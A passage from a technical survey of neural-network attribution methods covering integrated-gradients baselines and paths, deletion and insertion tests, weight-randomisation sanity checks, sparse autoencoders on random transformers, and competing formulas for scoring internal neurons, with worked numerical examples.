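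Baselines don't always matter this much. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) applied IG to feature maps, the grids of activations inside an image network, to measure how much a concept contributed to a class. Replacing the zero baseline with the dataset mean or matched random noise changed these scores little and mostly preserved their ranking, across five concept-class pairs and seven layers of each network. These scores were for whole concepts, though, and rankings of single units could be less stable.

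### How the alternatives work

Researchers have proposed many replacements for a single baseline and a straight line. Each one removes a choice and adds at least one other.

| Method | Choice removed | Choices added |
|---|---|---|
| Expected Gradients | the single baseline | the distribution of baselines and the number of draws |
| Guided IG | the straight line | the share of pixels to move at each step |
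| Blur IG | the baseline's colour and the straight line | the maximum amount of blur |
| Spectral IG | the straight line | how much the stages of the route overlap |
| FRInGe | the baseline image and the straight line | a target prediction, step limits, damping and smoothing |

Expected Gradients averages IG over many baselines. Running IG in full for each baseline would be slow, so, as *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes, the program draws the baseline and the point on the line together. It picks a random baseline x′ and a random α between 0 and 1, and computes

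(x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i at the point x′ + α(x − x′)

Expected Gradients averages over many baselines drawn from a distribution. In the saturation example, IG gave x = 2 a score of 1 with baseline 0 and a score of 0 with baseline 1. If the two baselines are equally likely, Expected Gradients gives 0.5. This equals the output at the input minus the average output at the baselines, so a version of completeness still holds. But 0.5 is not the right score for a comparison with either baseline alone.

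Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether averaging over baselines just postpones the problem, because someone now has to choose the distribution. They favour the training data because supervised learning already assumes that new inputs come from the same source. Averaging also takes more computation. With the same number of samples, Expected Gradients converged more slowly than IG, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) criticises it for needing many passes through the network.

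Guided IG keeps the baseline but adapts the path to the network. At each step, it moves the pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values and leaves the others for later. Kim and colleagues set it to move 10% of the pixels at a time. This ordering is meant to avoid regions with steep, erratic gradients, which add noise to the scores.

*Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) introduced Blur IG, which starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. At each stage, the program multiplies every pixel's gradient by the pixel's change since the previous stage, and it adds up the results across stages. The analyst has to set the maximum blur high enough to leave no information in the starting image. Wang and colleagues note that an image blurred without limit converges to its own mean value everywhere, so the method still has a baseline, close to the image's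 mean colour, but follows a curved path from it. One advantage of the curved path is that a pixel that starts and ends at the same value can still receive credit, because its value can change in between, which is impossible on a straight line.

Spectral IG subtracts the baseline from the image and applies singular value decomposition to the difference, which writes a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns ordered from largest to smallest. In photographs, the largest patterns mostly capture overall shapes and the smallest capture texture and noise. The path from the baseline to the image adds the large patterns first. A setting controls how much the stages of adding patterns overlap. At its maximum of 1, all patterns grow at the same rate, which is ordinary IG.

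Raising that setting from 0.5 to 0.6 cut DiffID from 0.342 to 0.230 on ImageNet with ResNet18. The idea behind the route also failed on text. When Kim and colleagues scored the words of film reviews for the language model BERT-base, Spectral IG at its usual setting of 0.4 reached 0.155, compared with 0.228 for IG. They explain that the largest patterns in a table of word representations don't generally carry the broad meaning of the text. They also acknowledge that their mathematical argument shows only that the route reconstructs the image efficiently, and that experiments must determine whether the scores are more faithful.

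FRInGe, the method by Martino and Tschiatschek that aims for a prediction with equal class probabilities, plans its route in the space of predictions:

1. It takes the square root of each class probability. The squares of these roots add up to 1, so every prediction becomes a point on a sphere.
2. It draws the shortest arc from the current prediction to the equal-probability one and marks waypoints along it. For two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the halfway waypoint is about 0.72 and 0.28.
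3. Starting from the original image, it makes small changes that bring the network's prediction towards each waypoint in turn.
4. It adds up the gradients along the series of images it has passed through, and reverses the sign so that the scores run from the baseline to the input.

The equal-probability target follows *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022), which used the same idea of an uninformative prediction to choose a baseline image. When Martino and Tschiatschek varied their settings one at a time, the two that mattered most were the limit on how far the image could move in one step and the strength of the smoothing, both of which are harder to interpret than a black baseline.

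The path from baseline to input does not affect the score if only one thing differs between them. *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) scores concepts such as "striped", representing each as a direction in a network's activations. One of its baselines is the same activation with some of the concept removed. Since only the concept differs, its score is the whole change in output, which does not have to be divided among features. The analyst still has to decide how much of the concept to remove.

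### The number of steps

Sturmfels and colleagues recommend using completeness to check whether there are enough steps. The analyst adds up the scores, compares the total with the change in output, and uses more steps if the gap is large. Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 points for Inception V4, while Kim and colleagues used 200 for most methods.

This check can miss errors that cancel. Suppose a network computes s(x) − s(y), where s is the saturation function from before, with input (2, 2) and baseline (0, 0). The correct IG scores are 1 and −1. Five evenly spaced points ending at the input give 0.8 and −0.8, and a single point at the input gives 0 and 0. Each pair adds up to 0, the true change in output, so all three pass the check. Comparing the individual scores at two step counts would reveal the error.

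In FRInGe, limiting how far each step could move usually made the scores add up more accurately. But it also made the baseline less neutral, because it left the final prediction further from the equal-probability target.

Attribution scores also depend on where along the path the large gradients occur. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the output of Inception V4 along the straight line and found that it rose steeply near the baseline and then levelled off, so much of the credit came from images still close to the baseline. Sarpong and Commey point out that the early part of a path from zero lies outside the range of the training data, where nothing in training constrains the gradients. Adding steps measures those gradients more precisely without making them more relevant to real photographs.

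### States that the system never visits

This problem is easier to see in scientific data, because the laws of a system determine which inputs are possible. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) studied Lorenz-63, a set of three equations from a simplified model of convection. Its solutions settle onto a butterfly-shaped region called the attractor. The researchers trained a small network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance.

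The all-zero state is a poor baseline here because it is an unstable equilibrium of the equations that lies off the attractor, so the system never visits it. Higgs and colleagues used the mean state for IG instead, but warned that a mean may also be a state that never occurs. This problem with means is common when there are many variables. Even if both endpoints are realistic, the straight line between them may pass through states with no physical meaning.

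Because the equations are known, Higgs and colleagues could calculate reference scores without the network. They used the formulas for the plain gradient, gradient × input and IG, with exact gradients from the equations in place of the network's. Apart from one LRP rule, the sizes of the attribution scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for the same family of methods, and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. So the network's IG scores were close to what IG would give for the real system. But the IG reference also needs a baseline, so this agreement can't show whether the mean was a sensible baseline.

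A specific scientific question can provide a better reason for choosing a baseline. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues on a network that estimates the global mean temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of 0°C everywhere, the scores accounted for the difference between the network's prediction of 15.4°C and 0°C, and they covered much of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they accounted for how much warmer 2022 was than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and mid-latitude oceans. With the map for 2025, they accounted for a difference of only 0.3°C and were small. All three baselines are physically defensible, but a reader who mistook one set of scores for another would draw the wrong conclusion about which regions mattered.

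### Deletion scores need a baseline too

The deletion and insertion tests meant to determine which method or baseline is best themselves depend on a baseline, which is the value that replaces each removed pixel. A replacement is necessary because the network needs a value for every input.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that, even for linear models, which attribution method scores best depends on how the deletion test alters pixels. If the test replaces pixels with zero, IG and gradient × input achieve the best possible deletion score. If it adds uniform noise to each pixel instead, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

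The earlier linear model, F = 3a + 2b, shows why when a = 1 and b = 4. Setting a to zero changes the output by 3 and setting b to zero changes it by 8, so b matters more. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes the output by 1.5 through a and by 1 through b, so a matters more. Gradient × input gives 3 and 8, the same values as the first test, and the gradient gives 3 and 2, the same ratio as the second. Each test gives a better score to the method that makes the same comparison, though neither test is wrong.

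Picard and colleagues found the same dependence in a deep network. They ran deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet50 classifier and over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the deleted pixels. SRG, a score designed to make such rankings consistent, didn't fully do so when they tested it with more methods and replacements.

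Two other experiments suggest that methods score better when their baseline or path resembles the replacement used in the test. Sturmfels and colleagues ran deletion tests on 1,000 images, and the blurred baseline performed especially well when they deleted pixels by blurring them. Martino and Tschiatschek also used blur as the replacement when they compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six networks. Blur IG had the best insertion and deletion scores among the existing methods, and Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may be partly because its path is similar to the test. FRInGe did best on a different measure, which also checks whether the sizes of the attribution scores track changes in confidence. It beat all ten methods on five of the six networks in the insertion version of that measure.

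In Picard and colleagues' experiments, changing the replacement affected insertion rankings much less, but this stability is misleading. An insertion test starts with an image made only of replacement pixels, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Methods therefore score well mostly by quickly restoring something familiar. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images. Kim and colleagues use DiffID because they expect the subtraction to cancel the distortions from altered images. That is doubtful if the two scores come from such different kinds of image. They also don't state which replacement they used, so readers can't tell whether the test favoured one of their three baselines.

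Picard and colleagues looked for a replacement for deleted parts of an image that removes information without making the image unfamiliar to the network, and none of the existing options did both. Most of the filler images even led the network to predict some class confidently. Realistic content from a generative model can also fail. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a deletion test will remove the snow, and the generative model will fill the gap with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead construct an image for which the activations feeding the network's last layer are close to zero. This balanced the two goals better, but each network needs its own image, so results for different networks are no longer based on the same replacement.

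Changing the test can also reorder the methods. Kim and colleagues also used ROAD, a variant designed to keep the shape of the removed area from revealing what was there. With the VGG16 classifier on ImageNet, Guided IG outperformed IG on DiffID (0.281 vs. 0.240) but did worse on ROAD (0.196 vs. 0.207). The evidence for Blur IG and Spectral IG is stronger because both outperformed IG on both tests with all three networks, although IG started from a black image every time.

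### Retraining after removal

A network may lose accuracy on images with filler because its training images had none. RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), a test that Hooker and colleagues proposed, addresses this by training on filler. The experimenter replaces the highest-scoring pixels in every training and test image with filler, trains a new network from scratch and measures its accuracy. The new network can learn to ignore the filler, so a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the removed pixels were informative. Kim and colleagues ran ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. After they removed the top half of the pixels as ranked by Spectral IG, accuracy fell to about 30%, lower than for any other method they compared.

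ROAR takes a lot of computation, and it has a more basic weakness that Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate with two highly correlated features. Suppose a network uses only the first feature, and an attribution method correctly gives that feature all the credit. When the experimenter removes it and retrains, the new network uses the second feature and is about as accurate as before. ROAR would count this as a failure of the method, even though its scores were correct for the original network. The test measures how much accuracy a retrained network loses without the removed pixels, and the original network may have depended on different pixels.

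## Tests on networks with randomised weights

While deletion tests alter the image, another kind of test keeps it the same, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and compares the saliency maps from before and after. If a map barely changes, it can't have depended much on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this kind.

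### The two tests

The weight test starts with a trained network. The experimenter replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random ones and computes a saliency map, then repeats this one layer further down each time until every layer is random. In a variant, only one layer at a time is random and the others keep their trained weights.

The label test uses a second network, trained on the same images with their labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained it until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. On new images it did no better than guessing. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map for a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, the map could not explain how scans relate to diagnoses.

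"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. It ran both tests on smaller networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. It compared maps using Spearman rank correlation, both on signed scores and on absolute values, which treat evidence for and against a class alike. It also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches at the same position in two images, and a measure of edge directions. As a check, it compared gradient maps with random noise, and the similarity was close to 0 on all of these measures.

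| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | map changes | map changes |
| GradCAM | map changes | map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × input and IG | signs change, but the object stays visible | signs change, but the object stays visible |
| Guided backpropagation | map hardly changes | map changes, but most of the digit still scores positive |

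GradCAM produces a coarse map from the gradients at the network's last layer of image filters. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that GradCAM and the plain gradient pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail. Guided GradCAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the GradCAM map. For one X-ray, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate bone age and for the same network with completely random weights.

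The result for IG and gradient × input depends on the measure. The rank correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception were randomised. But the rank correlation of absolute values and the SSIM stayed much higher, and people could still make out the bird in the maps after several stages of randomisation. An analyst could easily mistake such a map for a real explanation.

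### Why guided backpropagation fails

Guided backpropagation fails because it blocks negative signals at ReLU units. Suppose a pixel feeds 1,000 active hidden units, each with a weight of 1, and each unit feeds the output with a random weight of +1 or −1. The true gradient for the pixel is the sum of those 1,000 signs, which is typically about 32 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. The guided backpropagation score is the number of positive weights, which is about 500, give or take 16.

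A second pixel that feeds only 200 active units gets a score of about 100. If we draw new random weights, the two true gradients can change size and sign independently, but guided backpropagation still gives the first pixel about five times the score of the second. That ratio comes from the first layer and from which units the image activates. The image activates units whose filters match it, so adding up those filters gives something that looks like the image.

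Nie, Zhang and Patel analysed this effect mathematically in 2018. Adebayo and colleagues summarise the analysis as showing that, under certain conditions, replacing the weights with random ones does not affect guided backpropagation or deconvolution, and that both methods seem to recover part of the input.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf extended the criticism to many other modified backward rules in *When Explanations Lie* (2020). Some versions of LRP pass credit backward only in non-negative shares, and repeating this over many layers erases where the credit started. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends 60% of its credit to the unit directly below and 40% to the other. If all the credit starts at the first unit, then after three layers the first unit has 0.504 of it and the second has 0.496. If it all starts at the second unit, these shares are reversed, so the two maps are almost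 identical even though they explain different units.

### Why multiplying by the input hides the weights

Gradient × input, like IG with a black baseline, gives black pixels a score of zero whatever the network's weights are. For five pixels with values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, a trained network might produce the scores 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and −0.3, and a random one 0, 0, 0, −0.5 and 0.7. The signs are opposite, but a map of absolute values highlights the same two pixels in both cases. To isolate this effect, Adebayo and colleagues kept the image fixed and multiplied it by random numbers instead of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially when many pixels were zero.

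In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the weight test using IG with and without the factor (x_i − x′_i). On an Inception network, the maps without the factor soon looked random, while those with it still showed the image. Removing the factor almost halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomisation, though it also gave up completeness. But the Spearman correlation was close to zero for both versions as soon as the last layer was randomised. IG with the factor therefore fails the test under SSIM but passes under signed rank correlation.

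Both versions passed on text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and the typical similarity after randomisation was near zero with or without the factor. IG scores each number in a token's representation separately. Adding these up to get one score per token lets positive and negative values cancel, so little of the input's own pattern survives. The researchers averaged over only ten examples, but the cancellation is a good reason to expect different results for images and text.

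Even a plain gradient map can show outlines that training did not produce. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Pixels in a uniform region have the same pattern of active units, so they get the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

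### The images and the network affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some failures may come from the images rather than the method. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may too. The two maps can then match even if the method is sensitive to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show a single centred object.

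In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenter uses for the comparison. They therefore average the difference between maps over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σ_t [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the saliency map for image x and network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, and M′ is a random network. The weight test of Adebayo and colleagues is the case where all the tasks are ordinary.

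Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks in which they knew what a correct map should highlight:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which digits were incomplete.
- They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to classify the digit and another the added shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two ImageNet pictures together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and took the label from only one of them. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy.

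Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the randomisation test on the tasks with several objects. Both methods highlighted the relevant object when the network was trained, but with a random network their maps for the paired pictures covered both pictures.

This shows that a guided backpropagation map can reflect what a network has learned, but not that it reflects the upper layers. Yona and Greenfeld designed the tasks so that the early layers of the trained network would differ from those of a random one, and the example with 1,000 units shows that guided backpropagation depends on the first layer. They also based their conclusion on looking at example maps rather than on similarity scores. They say that the test may be too weak to tell methods apart, even when done carefully.

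The type of network matters too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and IG on three networks that locate objects in photographs. They used six visual criteria to rate how the maps changed, with 15 detections for each combination of method and network.

| Network | Guided backpropagation | IG |
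|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

A higher rating means greater sensitivity to the weights. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so guided backpropagation has no signals to block and behaves like the plain gradient. This fits the explanation of why the method fails elsewhere. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern that kept the SSIM high. Padmanabhan and colleagues say in one passage that every method passes and in another that Faster R-CNN fails, which is possible because the test has no agreed threshold.

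### The order of the layers and the similarity measure

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from conflicting results from two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation does worse than gradient-based methods on weight-randomisation tests. But when they ran a deletion test on three classifiers and 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with blurred patches, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient × input and IG. They acknowledge that a different replacement might have changed the deletion results, but they also found two problems with the weight-randomisation test.

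One problem is that noise gets an excellent result. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the similarity is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 makes the second factor about 0.5, and a covariance of 0 makes it about 0.005. Unrelated noise has a covariance of 0, so a method that outputs nothing but noise appears almost perfectly sensitive to the weights. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage in this test even if their scores are no better.

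The other problem is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. The network computes g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't respond to a pixel, neither does the network, whatever g is, so the correct score for that pixel is zero both before and after randomisation.

Large activations in φ also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random layer, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. A theorem by Binder and colleagues shows that the chance of the second group's total contribution exceeding a positive contribution from the first is at most about 3%. Networks with skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more of this influence. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer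 of ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. A correct saliency map should therefore change little, but the test would give a better score to an incorrect map that changed more.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They also mention randomising from the bottom up, which destroys the strongly activated features first.

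Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, identify a third problem with the original test and propose two repaired versions. The original test rescaled every map by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods.

Their smoothed version averages the maps for 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing networks. This removed some of the advantage of gradient-based methods, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains only a small part of the difference between methods.

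Their other version compares no pairs of maps. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, H = −Σ p_i log p_i, where p_i is the share of scores in bin i. The result is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

(H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become less orderly when the network's weights are randomised, so their version of the test compares the map's entropy before and after. None of the ten methods they tested was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. The test is fast and avoids SSIM, but entropy does not depend on where the scores are. If randomisation moved all the high scores from a dog to the tree behind it without changing their values, the result would be 0, the same as for a map that did not change.

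### What passing the test shows

Passing this test shows that a map depends on the randomised weights, for the network, images and similarity measure tested. It doesn't show that the scores are correct. For example, a method that multiplies every gradient by −1 gets the direction of every effect wrong. It still passes exactly when the gradient does, because flipping the sign of both maps leaves their similarity unchanged.

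The test also can't show which baseline to use. IG uses the network's gradients with either a black or a white baseline, so both versions can pass while giving the same pixel different scores.

A method can also pass after a fairly simple modification. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) makes the labels compete for pixels by using the gradients of all the logits, instead of only the chosen one, and zeroing features it treats as irrelevant. With this change, gradient × input and LRP pass. The paper suggests that the maps may also be better, but passing is not evidence of that.

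A failure can be more informative than a pass, once the analyst has ruled out other reasons why the maps stayed similar. The network's behaviour may have barely changed, the image may contain only one object, or taking absolute values may have hidden a change of sign. The case against guided backpropagation is stronger than the test result alone because its backward rule explains why it fails. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a method that ignores the weights is unsuitable for tasks such as finding errors in a trained model, but that its maps may still contain information about the architecture.

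### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers have since applied the weight test to language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents each of a model's activations with a few units, called latents, drawn from a much larger set. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one understandable concept. An SAE can have tens of thousands of latents, too many for people to inspect, so researchers ask a language model to describe each one from passages that activate it. They then test whether the description predicts where else the latent is active.

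Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores differ between trained and random models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random values with the original mean and variance
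- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) and output matrix kept
- the model as it was before training
- a control version of the trained model that received new random embeddings every time a token occurred, so that the same word never had the same representation twice

Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion parameters described each latent, then judged whether marked tokens in other passages fitted the description. Heap and colleagues scored these judgements by the chance that a correctly marked example ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

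In the largest Pythia model, the results for the trained version and all three random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. An earlier study of one-layer models also found that such scores separated trained from random networks, so the problem seems greater in larger models.

The control helps explain why random models score so well. A random network still processes the same token the same way each time, so a latent can respond reliably to one word. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one latent responded to "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or shoes. A description of such a latent is easy to write and confirm.

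Heap and colleagues measured the complexity of each latent by the entropy of its activation across different tokens. The entropy is 0 if the latent responds to a single token and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, the entropy rose in later layers. In the random ones, it tended to be lower and did not rise in the same way. The trained models therefore contained more complex latents, but the average interpretability score did not reveal the difference.

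Random layers can preserve structure in their inputs. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z lists how strongly each of many concepts is present, mostly zeros, and D gives each concept a direction. A random weight matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an SAE may still find z. Experiments with small artificial networks suggested that random networks may even make activations sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

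The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On the model with one billion parameters, an SAE with twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time was clearly worse at reconstructing activations, but its interpretability scores were similar. As Heap and colleagues say, these results do not rule out that SAEs find something useful in trained models. A high score means that a latent is easy to describe, which is weak evidence that training produced it.

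### Testing findings against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the same problem affects most of the field. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because a standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, it found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper argues that researchers should treat explanations of neural networks as statistical inferences and test them against explicit alternatives, such as a network with the same architecture and random weights.

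To run such a test, the researcher chooses a number T that measures how well an explanation fits, then applies the entire method to the real network and to B randomised ones. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

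The paper demonstrates this with probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations, using 100 randomised networks for each test. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech differed significantly only at the middle layers. In a small Pythia model, probes for the locations of places explained about 45% of the variance from the token embeddings alone and about 38% after random layers. Probes on the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than those on random layers.

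The comparison with random layers measures what the trained layers add. A layer that does no better than random can still contain the information. For instance, parts of speech can largely be read from the token embeddings, and random layers preserve much of this information.

Instead of randomising the whole network, a researcher can randomise a single block, rotate the activations randomly, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. The comparison has to match the claim, and for attribution scores a random network is sometimes the wrong choice. The paper suggests letting T be the correlation between attribution scores and the measured effects of interventions. But in a linear model, gradient × input exactly predicts the effect of setting a feature to zero, whether the coefficients are trained or random. The correlation is therefore 1 in every network and p is 1, although the scores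 are perfect. A random network is a suitable comparison for the claim that training created a mechanism, but not for the claim that the scores are accurate. For a claim that particular neurons control refusal, a closer comparison is an intervention on randomly chosen neurons in the same trained model.

The paper also states that full randomisation leaves no "dead salmon" findings, which is too strong. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level still gives a false positive up to 5% of the time. In a model with 229,376 neurons, the smallest count in the study by Li and Subramani, testing every neuron separately could produce about 11,500 false positives. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, and reaching that lower threshold would take about 4.6 million randomised networks. Selecting a set of neurons first and running one test on the whole set takes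 far less computation.

Some researchers now build such comparisons into their procedures. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) describes a method for finding what a model's neurons respond to, with nine checks to run for every new combination of model and prompt set. Two of the checks compare the result with what the arithmetic or the sampling alone could produce. If either fails, the researcher should not interpret the neurons. The other seven measure how much the result depends on choices such as the number and length of the prompts.

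An explanation can fit a trained model better than any explanation fits a random network and still not be unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes this as the deeper problem. If a model has two separate pathways that can each produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only the first and a circuit containing only the second may both fit far better than anything in a random network. Researchers need further interventions on the trained model to tell the two circuits apart.

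## Scoring neurons inside a transformer: competing formulas and backward rules

Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for a network's inputs, such as pixels or words. But a neuron inside the network normally gets its value from the input, and it changes together with thousands of other neurons. To score it, an analyst has to decide what moves from the baseline to the actual value, and whether and how the other neurons change along the way. Researchers have done this in several ways, and the resulting formulas have confusingly similar names.

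### Four formulas

In the formulas below, F is the output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline input. The neuron's activation on the input x′ + α(x − x′) is y(α), so y(0) is its activation on the baseline and y(1) is its activation on x.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced conductance, which uses the chain rule to pick out the part of each input's IG score that passes through the neuron:

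conductance = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i] dα

This version is slow because it needs the gradient of the neuron with respect to every input, and Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form. Adding up (x_i − x′_i) × ∂y/∂x_i over all the inputs gives the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as α grows, so the separate inputs drop out:

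conductance = ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y] × y′(α) dα

Conductance is therefore a path method applied to a hidden layer. The path is the route the neurons' activations follow as the input moves in a straight line. A program can compute conductance by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step, then summing the products.

IG-inputs, which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024, follows the same input path. But it averages the gradients first and multiplies by the neuron's total change at the end:

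IG-inputs = [y(1) − y(0)] × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y at input x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

This equals conductance if the neuron changes at a constant rate along the path. Arora and colleagues consider it a misspecified version of conductance, which they call arguably the most principled way to apply IG to internal components. They also note that recent benchmarks don't use conductance.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, treat the neuron as if it were an input. Their formula, IG-activations, leaves the actual input in place and moves only the neuron's own activation:

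IG-activations = [y(1) − y(0)] × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y at input x, with the neuron set to y(0) + α(y(1) − y(0))] dα

Attribution patching uses a single gradient, usually the one at the actual input:

attribution patching = [y(1) − y(0)] × [∂F/∂y at input x]

Published formulas can give scores that differ in sign and scale. Marks and colleagues estimate what happens when the baseline activation replaces the actual one, so they subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the sign of every score. They also write IG-activations as a sum over the steps without dividing by the number of steps, as Arora and colleagues do in the appendix that compares these formulas. If the formula is taken literally, using ten steps would make each score about ten times too large but wouldn't change the ranking.

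The choice of path also determines which unusual states the model passes through. In a language model, IG-inputs blends the embeddings of two prompts, so halfway between "parent" and "parents" the model receives an embedding that corresponds to no word. IG-activations gives the model real text but sets the neuron to values it may never have for that text.

### A product of two neurons

Suppose a model multiplies two neurons, y₁ = x and y₂ = x², to get the output F = y₁ × y₂. As the input x goes from 0 to 1, both neurons and the output also go from 0 to 1. The gradient of F with respect to each neuron is the value of the other neuron.

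For conductance, y₁ grows at a rate of 1 while its gradient is α², so its score is ∫α² dα = 1/3. y₂ grows at a rate of 2α while its gradient is α, so its score is ∫2α² dα = 2/3. y₂ scores higher because it grows mostly late, when y₁ is already large. IG-inputs multiplies each neuron's average gradient by its total change of 1, which gives scores of 1/3 for y₁ and 1/2 for y₂. For IG-activations, only y₁ changes while y₂ stays at its final value of 1, so the gradient is 1 throughout and y₁ scores 1. The same holds for y₂.

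| Formula | Score of y₁ | Score of y₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| IG-inputs | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| IG-activations, each neuron moved alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| IG-activations, both neurons moved in the same run | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Attribution patching, gradient at x = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
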